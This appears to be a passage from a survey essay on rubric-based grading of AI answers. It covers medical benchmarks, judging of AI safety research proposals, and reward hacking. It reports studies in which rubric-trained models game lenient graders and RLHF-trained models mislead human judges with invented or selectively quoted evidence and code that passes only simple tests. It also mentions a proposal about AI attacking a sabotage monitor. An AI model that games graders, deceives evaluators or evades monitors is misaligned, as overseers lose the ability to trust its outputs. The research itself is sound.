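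score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points) = (46 − 10) / 75 = 0.48

Without the herbs, the answer would score 0.61. A single answer can have a negative score, but a model's overall score is its average over all conversations, limited to between 0 and 1.

Two of the rubric's criteria also seem to conflict. An answer that suggests light pressure to help a slow labour could gain seven points under one and lose ten under the other, in which light abdominal pressure is described as irrational. Hisada and colleagues also noticed inconsistencies in HealthBench. They warn that pooling criteria from several physicians can cause such inconsistencies, and they had one specialist revise each list as a whole.

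### How closely the grader matches physicians

A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets each criterion. To test it, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) later analysed these judgements. Usually two physicians judged the same criterion for the same answer, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

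That disagreement rate is higher than it sounds, because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree only about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so kappa is about 0.36. The physicians agreed much more than Shaib's editors did about slop, but less than olympiad graders did.

GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians, measured by macro-F1, was 0.709. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Guessing "met" at random, as often as the physicians chose it, would score about 0.5. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against physicians and 0.681 for physicians against one another. The model therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed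 with one another, though that is not a high standard.

These figures also cover only 34 general criteria that OpenAI applied to many conversations, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care. They don't show how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation. Physicians may find those easier to apply. In the Japanese adaptation, two physicians judged 911 criteria written for particular cases and agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51.

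The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medicine itself apparently did not cause disagreement, since they disagreed in only 13.4% of those cases. Rubric writers could avoid some disagreement by describing the patient's situation more fully, although Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that ambiguous or missing information explains only about 3% of the variation.

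### Criteria that catch hollow answers

HealthBench has no category for hollowness. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to the UK government's version of the test, 39% of criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. Another 16% concern awareness of context, such as asking for missing details, and the rest cover communication and following instructions. Agnoli and colleagues found that, in the questions they used, about 70% of criteria reward something an answer should include and 30% penalise something it should leave out. An answer could lose points for unsupported confidence under accuracy, or for generic advice under completeness or context, but these totals don't show how often physicians wrote criteria for either problem. None of the 14 criteria for the woman in labour penalises vagueness.

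A criterion that only checks whether something is present can still expose a hollow answer if the criterion specifies exactly what the answer should contain. The table shows two invented rubrics applied to the hollow potassium reply, whose claims were that potassium is a central consideration, that insulin and fluids interact with electrolytes in complex ways, and that levels can shift.

| Criterion | Points | Hollow reply |
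|---|---|---|
| *Rubric that names topics* | | |
| Says that potassium matters in ketoacidosis | 5 | Yes |
| Says that insulin affects electrolytes | 5 | Yes |
| Says that levels can change during treatment | 5 | Yes |
| **Score** | | **15/15** |
| *Rubric that names facts* | | |
| Says that insulin moves potassium from the blood into the cells | 7 | No |
| Says that the blood level can look normal despite large losses | 5 | No |
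| Says to replace potassium first if the level is low | 8 | No |
| **Score** | | **0/20** |

The good reply would get full marks on both rubrics. An expert still has to write the second one, but a person or model could apply it without knowing why potassium falls.

Combining several requirements in one criterion can also raise a hollow answer's score. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examines HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI test based on clinicians' questions. Many of its criteria award full points for "at least one of the following". In 52 of the 219 such criteria that Dixit and Hosseini could split, the answer had met exactly one item on the list. When they divided the points among the items and regraded the same answers, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points out of 100, depending on the models. The ranking of six models stayed the same.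 They acknowledge that the physicians may have wanted only one item.

Real answers show a similar gap between general and specific content. Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI-written summaries that appeared above the results. Among the criteria for accuracy and completeness, the summaries met 91% of the general ones but only 43% of those written for the particular question. Most of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content, not for mistakes. Generic answers would produce this pattern, but so would short ones, and the summaries averaged 283 words.

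A low score is weak evidence that an answer is hollow. Physicians who answered HealthBench questions without AI scored 0.13, according to Inspect Evals. With help from OpenAI's April 2025 models they scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone. In *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote answers to 285 cases, and other physicians judged that the answers met an average of 10 of the 30 criteria. The physicians who wrote the answers presumably knew what the rubrics required, but they probably wrote less than a language model would and left out things the patient did not need to hear. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

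### Question-specific and general rubrics

Dhole tested whether criteria written for a specific question help an LLM judge choose between a good and a bad answer. Physicians wrote the good answers, and a model wrote the bad ones to satisfy criteria taken from other questions. Judges chose the good answer most reliably with the physicians' criteria for that question, less reliably with 37 criteria shared by groups of questions, and least reliably with no criteria. The shared criteria often produced ties because both answers met them. But the bad answers were partly off-topic, which made the question-specific criteria look especially useful.

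In a harder test, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, used otherwise unchanged answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 HealthBench questions and had a model plant an error in each without seeing the rubrics. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

Most often, the error made no difference to the score. In one case, the altered answer gave a dose a hundred times too high and still scored about the same as the original. With ties counted as half a win, the original beat the altered version in 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 61% for question-specific criteria and 54% for general ones.

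So specific criteria helped only when a physician had foreseen the mistake. Physicians can list what an answer must contain much more easily than everything that might be wrong with it. The rubrics often covered errors such as telling a patient to wait when they need urgent care, but rarely the wrong doses and cut-offs. A checklist is therefore probably better for finding hollow answers, which mainly fail by leaving things out, than confident answers with a wrong number.

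In a separate experiment with pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers, Farrow and colleagues stripped a detailed rubric of the criteria that checked particular facts. On the hardest pairs, the judge's success fell from 79% to 66%, and ties rose from under 4% to 39%. The choice of judge mattered less with detailed rubrics than with general ones, which suggests that the rubric supplied knowledge the weaker judges lacked.

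Searching the web for evidence can catch some of the errors that rubrics miss. On 380 pairs of answers with tied rubric scores, an automated fact-checker found about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were justified.

### When every question needs an expert

A rubric that lists the facts for one question can't be used to grade another. Even the same question may need a new rubric in another country, where the emergency number, approved drugs and guidelines differ. When Hisada and colleagues compared their Japanese rubrics with a direct translation, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when regrading without any changes.

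The main drawback of writing rubrics is the expert time it takes. In *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), experts spent over ten hours writing one rubric for summaries of legal cases, although it then served for 100 cases. *Health-SCORE* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, medical criteria that are detailed but general enough to reuse.

Dhole asked whether a model could write the rubrics. Given only the question, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, tended to produce sensible but generic criteria. For the woman in labour, its criteria included recommending transfer and listing danger signs, but not advising her to work with the staff while waiting for transport. Giving the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions made its criteria more specific, though also more repetitive. The table shows how well scores from its rubrics tracked scores from the physicians' rubrics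 on the same answers.

| What the model saw besides the question | Rank correlation with physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Physicians' rubrics for random questions | 0.47 |
| Physicians' rubrics for similar questions | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.55 is too low for the model's rubrics to replace the physicians', and the method works only if physicians have already covered similar questions.

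Stronger models can do more of the work when they start from an expert's list. GPT-5.5, with web search, drafted the changes for the Japanese adaptation. Specialists accepted its proposals for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians approved 93.6% of the resulting criteria without knowing who had written each one. But physicians had already chosen and weighted the criteria that GPT-5.5 adapted, and deciding what to look for is the part that requires an expert's skill.

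*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not requiring physicians to say why they included a criterion or gave it a certain weight. It instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. These criteria are easier to justify, but they can draw only on what the guideline writers managed to write down, whereas a physician can add a criterion to a rubric without being able to explain why it matters.

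### Covering the topic without getting it right

The same problem appears in other professions. Ruan and colleagues collected 11 tasks from nine fields, including law, finance and chemistry, each with reference outputs that experts had written or approved. For each item on an expert's checklist, one model extracted what the tested model had written about it, and another compared that with the reference.

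The 11 models, from 2025 or earlier, wrote something relevant for over 67% of the items. But the best model's average F1, which counts only content that matches the reference, was 26.8%. A grader who checked only whether each item was present would have greatly overrated these texts. Part of the gap may be unfair to the models, since a lawyer could reasonably summarise a case differently from the reference.

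Two LLM judges agreed closely about which items matched, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.89 on four of the tasks. This shows that the comparison is consistent, but a lawyer or chemist might still disagree with it. Models grading HealthBench Professional agreed with each other almost as closely, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88.

Newer models do better on professional work, but their performance varies by field. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance, has 1,346 tasks from seven professional fields. Most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria, which experts wrote or revised from a model's draft. The best model scored 66% overall. GPT-5.4 scored 85% in finance but 43% in science and engineering.

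### Training models to satisfy a rubric

Rubric scores can also serve as training rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions, based on a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then answered each question 16 times. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers with the rubric, and training made higher-scoring answers more likely.

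The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's overall ratings from 1 to 10. A fixed list of general criteria worked less well. The team also compared sources of rubrics by training models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing them on 1,000 others:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Written by physicians | 34.8% |
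| Written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Written by a model without one | 32.0% |

Having a good answer to work from apparently mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the rubric. This resembles the finding in mathematics that models can write reasonable marking schemes once someone has solved the problem.

However, HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A model that had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would have scored well in both. The same method also produced a relative gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where exploiting a judge's weaknesses wouldn't help, so at least some of the improvement was real.

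In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much of such a gain is real. They trained the instruction-tuned version of the same small model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Measured against the judgments of human graders in medicine and science, these three models had macro-F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81.

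With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training scores kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. At regular intervals, the team looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to mark as met and measured what share of them all three panel models rejected. During training, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

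The graders' mistakes were of three kinds. In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer did not state. In the other 29%, it accepted a different idea or a mere mention of the topic as meeting the criterion. Even with a rubric that names specific facts, a grader that makes such mistakes might credit the hollow potassium reply with explaining which way potassium moves, because the reply mentions insulin and electrolytes.

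### Higher scores, worse answers

A better grader solved only part of the problem. Strong models preferred the trained model's answers when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics that mostly reward including content encourage longer answers with more claims, and so more chances to be wrong.

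The judges without rubrics were also language models, so the experiment doesn't show that physicians would have preferred the original answers. To test that, physicians would need to compare answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

Several teams have proposed fixes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets a model make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. In the rubric for the woman in labour, for example, an answer could recommend the herbs and still score 0.48. One alternative is to give points for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues give no credit to answers that meet fewer than ten of their 30 criteria, ten being the physicians' average.

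Another approach makes the rubric harder to learn. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for and repairs flaws in the rubric before training. Neither approach helps much if the rubric doesn't include what matters.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a reward for precision, the repair that comes closest to addressing hollowness. The reward includes a seven-point scale for whether an answer needs every part of its text, and an answer gets the top mark only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it. A specialist could cut the sentence about a reliable baseline from the hollow potassium reply without losing anything the trainee needs. But a judge who doesn't know why potassium falls might mistake that sentence for the explanation.

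## Judging AI safety research proposals

A research proposal has no answer key, because nobody knows what an experiment will show until someone runs it. Proposals differ in this way from health questions, where the physician writing the rubric knows the medicine, and from olympiad proofs, where the grader usually has a correct solution. In AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, even running the experiment may not settle much, because some of the work concerns systems that don't exist yet.

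Researchers still have to decide which projects to start, a judgement many call "taste". *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how much experienced safety researchers agree about proposals and whether language models can predict their preferences.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The team started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Models did most of the filtering that reduced these to three per question, partly by favouring proposals that resembled the human ones. This left 135 proposals, each under 300 words.

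One of them concerned software that monitors an AI system for sabotage. The aim was to find out whether a model that has worked under the monitor can attack it better than a model that has only read its specification. The plan compared three attackers. All would have the specification, but one would also have records of earlier work, and another would also have the monitor's true settings. If even the true settings gave no advantage, the answer would be no. A hollow version might be a plan to explore how monitoring side effects interact with attacker behaviour. It would include no specific comparison, so it could never produce a negative result.

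The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Their rubric asked them to score each proposal as if they were choosing projects for the fellowship:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | An idea at the level of a full-time, experienced researcher |
| 4 | A research trainee on a good day |
| 3 | A research trainee |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, but weak for a person |
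| 1 | A typical language model's idea |

Researchers used a rubric that described typical model ideas as conceptually weak, and they were instructed to judge the concepts rather than look for text that sounded like AI. A low score therefore comes close to meaning that a proposal is hollow, although a proposal can have plenty of substance and still not be worth spending four months on. About half of the scores were 1 or 2, and fewer than 2% were 5.

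Four researchers scored each set of three proposals alone. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, an average of ten minutes per proposal.

### From 53% to 77%

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two who had scored the same proposals but discussed them separately. The table shows how often these outside researchers agreed, so partners could not raise the rate merely by talking each other into a shared opinion. Guessing would give 50%.

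| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for the judgements that researchers held with strong confidence afterwards, about a fifth of the total. For a choice between two options with chance agreement at 50%, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, which gives 0.06 before discussion and 0.36 for the confident judgements after it. The physicians on HealthBench also reached about 0.36, but across all their judgements.

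The discussions may not have improved even the confident judgements. The rise from 59% to 68% is based on only 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, so chance could explain it. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, which counts in favour of discussion. Talking may have added information or taught researchers which of their opinions to doubt.

The benchmark uses two further filters. The first keeps only pairs that one confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Among proposals for the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83%, though on only 18 comparisons. The scores are meant to be absolute, so the team could also pair proposals for different questions. For those pairs, the same filter raised agreement from 64% to 79%. The second filter limits each proposal to ten appearances, because one proposal had appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining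 pairs. This left 92 pairs.

To get the 77% estimate for these pairs, the team took one outside researcher's score for each proposal and checked which was higher, because often no outside researcher had scored both. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both. The estimate depends on which pairs the limit on appearances removed. When the team removed pairs at random instead, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%.

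### What the filters leave out

Removing pairs on which researchers are split can raise agreement without anyone judging better. This is a reasonable way to build a test, because a model can't learn much from those pairs or be evaluated well on them. But 77% describes how well researchers agree on clear cases, and a research manager needs the most help with unclear ones.

Recordings of the discussions give some idea of what those other cases involve. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

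| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
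| Other | 19% |

Discussion can correct a misreading or fill a gap in someone's knowledge of the literature, but it is less likely to resolve the two largest causes of disagreement. In one exchange, a researcher preferred a simple study of whether attempts to bypass a model's safeguards leave side effects, because she saw it as the natural first step. Her partner thought the idea lacked novelty. They understood each other but kept their rankings. An experiment could resolve a dispute about what a technique does, but not one about how much novelty should count.

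The filters also narrowed the range of researchers represented. Each of the 92 labels records one person's preference, and two of the ten people supplied 65 of them, while four supplied none. Outsiders agreed with the most frequent contributor 59% of the time before discussion, and with 62% of that person's confident judgements after it, so those labels are reliable mostly because of the two-point gap. A model could do badly on the benchmark partly because its choices don't match two people's tastes.

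### Nineteen models

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the researchers' rubric and asked them which proposal in each pair a particular researcher had scored higher. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with and without the question that had prompted the proposals, and the team averaged that model's answers.

Fable 5 did best, at 60%. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 59%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, at 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 was outside the range of chance, and only narrowly. Even that is weak evidence, because Fable 5's score was the best of 19 results, and the best of 19 would typically be about 60% if every model were guessing.

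Some evidence suggests Fable 5's score was more than luck. As the model spent more effort on reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. But the rankings are fragile. When the team asked models for their own opinion instead of a prediction, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, rose from 56% to 62%.

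The gap between models and researchers is also uncertain. Four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs that remain without them, the estimate for researchers falls to 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, which halves the gap. The conditions also differed, because the researchers who provided the labels had talked to a colleague and the models had not.

Newer models did not reliably score higher. The three highest scores that Baig and colleagues report came from models released in June and July 2026. But Opus 5, the newest of the 19, scored 51%, while Haiku 4.5, nine months older, scored 56%.

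### The rubric in the hands of a model

The team tested whether written guidance helps by giving models no help, the rubric, examples of the researchers' judgements, or both. The examples covered 30 other questions and included the full proposals, scores, rankings and written comments. The table shows accuracy for the five models the paper discusses most and the average for all 19.

| Model | No help | Rubric | Examples | Both |
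|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average of all 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

The rubric improved 15 of the 19 models, but the average rose only from just below chance to just above it. Adding examples to the rubric helped 12 models and hurt six. With both, the models averaged about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for the researchers. Differences for individual models are uncertain because they rest on few pairs. Fable 5's 14-point gain from the rubric, for example, amounts to about 13 pairs.

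This directly tests whether a written guide can replace an expert, but the team wrote the guide beforehand to calibrate the researchers, so it is not a record of their skill. Nobody asked the researchers afterwards what they had looked for, whereas Russell and colleagues did ask the readers who recognised AI-written articles. The rubric also defines its levels by who might have had the idea, which helps only readers who already know what such people's ideas are like. The gap Polanyi described between a definition and the examples it relies on is unusually wide here.

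With only the rubric, the researchers did little better than the models. They had read it before scoring anything, and they agreed 53% of the time. The rubric may not have given the models enough information, and it wasn't enough for the researchers either until they discussed the proposals and dropped the judgements they were unsure of.

### How the models went wrong

Some models were inconsistent. Swapping the order of two proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average, and asking again in the same order changed it by 16. Fable 5's changed by about 4 points in both cases. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the scores average over both orders.

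The models also didn't follow the rubric's instruction to judge an idea's content and not how well it answered the question. The rubric excluded that criterion because all the proposals met it well enough. When both proposals addressed the same question, about 42% of the models' written justifications still relied mainly on that criterion, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs with different questions but on only 31% of pairs that shared one. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the shared-question pairs by an average of 17 points, though there are only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 rose to 47%, which is about the accuracy of guessing.

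When given examples, models often resorted to crude rules about what a researcher liked. One justification described a researcher as a conservative scorer who usually gave a 3 and marked down work that relied heavily on synthetic data. It then compared the two proposals on that basis, with little about whether either would make AI safer. Baig and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the model learned accidental features of the examples. The term is fair, but the model had been instructed to predict one named rater's taste and to notice how harsh that rater was. The model's stated reasons may also not be what determined its choice, as with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

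Another test suggests that some models could detect a quality the researchers cared about but gave it no weight when judging proposals. The team asked models which proposal in each pair was more important, more practical and more novel. The table gives the correlations for Opus 4.8.

| Opus 4.8's rating of | Correlation with its own preferences | Correlation with researchers' preferences |
|---|---|---|
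| Importance | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Practicality | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| Novelty | −0.04 | 0.51 |

Opus 4.8 chose the proposals it rated as important, but those ratings had almost no relation to the researchers' choices. Its novelty ratings matched the researchers' choices fairly well, but it didn't use them to choose. Dawes's remedy for the same fault in people would be to collect the model's ratings and add them up with a formula. Nobody has tried this on new pairs of proposals, and it would produce a judge that agrees with these researchers, who may overrate novelty.

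The way the team selected proposals may have made the test harder for models in particular. Opus 4.6 had already discarded most of the drafts, so the test used only proposals that a language model had kept. The remaining differences between them would tend to be ones that models don't detect.

### Reviewers' scores, citations and results

The researchers' preferences are a proxy for whether the projects would have succeeded. Nobody observed those outcomes. A researcher who has spent ten minutes with a proposal may prefer one that reads well. Other teams have used different proxies.

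*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models from 2026 or earlier could tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. It based its labels on the soundness scores that peer reviewers gave papers at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. It kept papers on which confident reviewers agreed and dropped those with middling scores. A model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, without the results, to produce 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

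| Instruction to the models | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 points |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 points |

The strict instruction made the models harsher but, on average, no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model under the standard instruction, rejected every proposal under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, approving 28% of the unsound proposals instead of 72% while still approving two-thirds of the sound ones.

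A proposal counts as sound here if its planned experiments can test its hypothesis, whether or not the hypothesis is worth testing. The reviewers had also seen the results, and disappointing ones may have lowered their opinion of a reasonable plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the standard instruction, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

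*TastyBench*, a 2025 project by Parv Mahajan and two colleagues, ranked 38 papers on training language models by how quickly each had gathered citations, then asked models to compare the underlying ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. Citation speed measures how soon other researchers find a paper useful or fashionable. It favours techniques that are easy to reuse, while a careful study showing that a tempting research direction is useless may attract few citations.

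*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with what researchers in the same field published the following year. The proposals covered similar topics and methods but rarely included the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. Experts who compared the proposals with the papers, without knowing which were which, found the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. A well-written proposal with a weak plan is close to hollow text. However, the human papers described finished projects, so the researchers already knew what had worked.

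Actual results would be a better standard. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem, and they designed experiments, saw the results and designed more, while a separate coding agent did the programming. A model's score was the amount of computing it needed to match the best human expert on each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So poor scores on TASTE don't show that models lack research judgement in general.

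One difference is that these models could learn from each result before making their next choice. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments and picked the one they thought best before running any. Their forecasts of the outcomes beat a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiment they picked was better than the one they had listed first. Kahneman and Klein's condition of quick feedback may matter for models as well as people.

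### Safety research that people cannot easily check

If AI systems improve quickly, people may need AI to do much of the safety research. Some of this research has a measurable goal, such as making a model deceive less often on an agreed test. For harder questions, such as how to tell whether a future model is hiding its intentions, people or models have to judge the research directly. Anthropic cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automating research on such questions is dangerous because flawed human judgement can miss errors.

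A real selection round gives some support to this worry. In December 2025, before building the benchmark, Baig's team had a model write 40 proposals, chose the best two and entered them in the fellowship's selection round. None of the selectors knew or noticed that a model had written them. One proposal came 37th out of 74, ahead of about half of the human proposals, and the other came last. The last-placed proposal was to sort ways of formatting a model's reasoning into categories and test which made that reasoning more faithful, meaning truer to how the model reached its answer. It gave no hypothesis about which format would work or why, and much of it would read just as well with "honesty" in place of "faithfulness".

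The selectors may have rejected that proposal for being hollow, though the paper doesn't record their reasons. If so, they spotted the weakness without recognising the author, the reverse of what Russell's readers did. Baig and colleagues think the better result came partly from models being able to produce good proposals and partly from reviewers having too little time, at most 30 minutes.

In a further comparison, researchers preferred proposals from the team's elaborate system about half the time, whether the alternative came from a human or from the plain model. They also agreed with one another about half the time, so the result can't show that the three sources were equally good. These researchers did not discuss the proposals with one another or report their confidence. An organisation that screened hundreds of AI-written proposals this way would be choosing more or less at random.

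A model could do the screening instead. The prompted models in these tests weren't reliable enough, but training may work better. *TIGER* (2026) trained reward models on two PhD researchers' ratings of research ideas and tested how often each model picked the idea a given researcher preferred.

| Whose ratings the reward model learned from | Matched researcher 1 | Matched researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
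| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Three language models (range) | 54.4–67.1% | 45.8–62.0% |

Each researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences almost as well as their own, so the reward models had learned more than personal quirks. But the reward models learned only what two people liked, whereas the detector Pangram learned from texts of known authorship. *TIGER* then uses them to train a model to write ideas that its researcher will prefer. This training rewards an appealing idea whether or not the experiment would work.

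## When models are trained on readers' approval

Training a model on readers' preferences, as *TIGER* did with research ideas, could make its work better or only more appealing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which happens by asking people to judge models' answers from before and after RLHF, on tasks with known right answers.

### Higher approval, similar accuracy

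In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage with two possible answers, picked one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a short program to solve a problem. Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards for such work:

| Reward | Reading task | Programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, which developers want | Matches the answer that several readers chose without a time limit | Passes every test for the problem, 34 on average |
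| Human rating, which developers can measure | One reader's verdict within 3 minutes | One programmer's verdict within 10 minutes |
| Training proxy, which developers use in RLHF | A reward model's score | Passes the two simplest tests |

Developers use a proxy because paying people to rate every answer during training would cost too much. The programming proxy's judgments correlated with the programmers' at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 among the programmers themselves.

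For the reading task, the team ran the training twice, each time with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs, and they could run each one on tests they wrote. None of the judges knew which answers came from the trained model, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

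| | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. With the specialised reward model, readers would accept about 82 of 200 wrong answers before training and about 130 after it, and they judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance.

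The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. People didn't try less hard either. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

### How the wrong answers changed

Before training, arguments for wrong answers often had flaws that were easy to spot. One started as a defense of answer A and ended as a defense of B, and others quoted evidence irrelevant to the question. After training, the arguments supported one answer throughout and quoted material that seemed to back it. Some of this material was invented, and some was real but selectively quoted. Selective quotation is harder to catch because a reader who checks the passage will find the quoted text there.

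Wrong programs changed in a similar way. The untrained model tended to divide its programs into small functions, so a programmer could find the faulty one by reading. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer small functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Programmers therefore relied more on running tests, but they wrote only three to five, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the programmer tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the programmer's first test. Training did not use the programmers' tests, but they were probably much like the simple tests it did use.

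Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. Accuracy improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading task, the arguments became unconvincing because the reward depended only on the answer. The problem therefore seems to come more from using readers' approval as a proxy for correctness than from reinforcement learning in general.

### What the reward model could not see

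The reading result has a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 482. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passages at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

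They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but went back to shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

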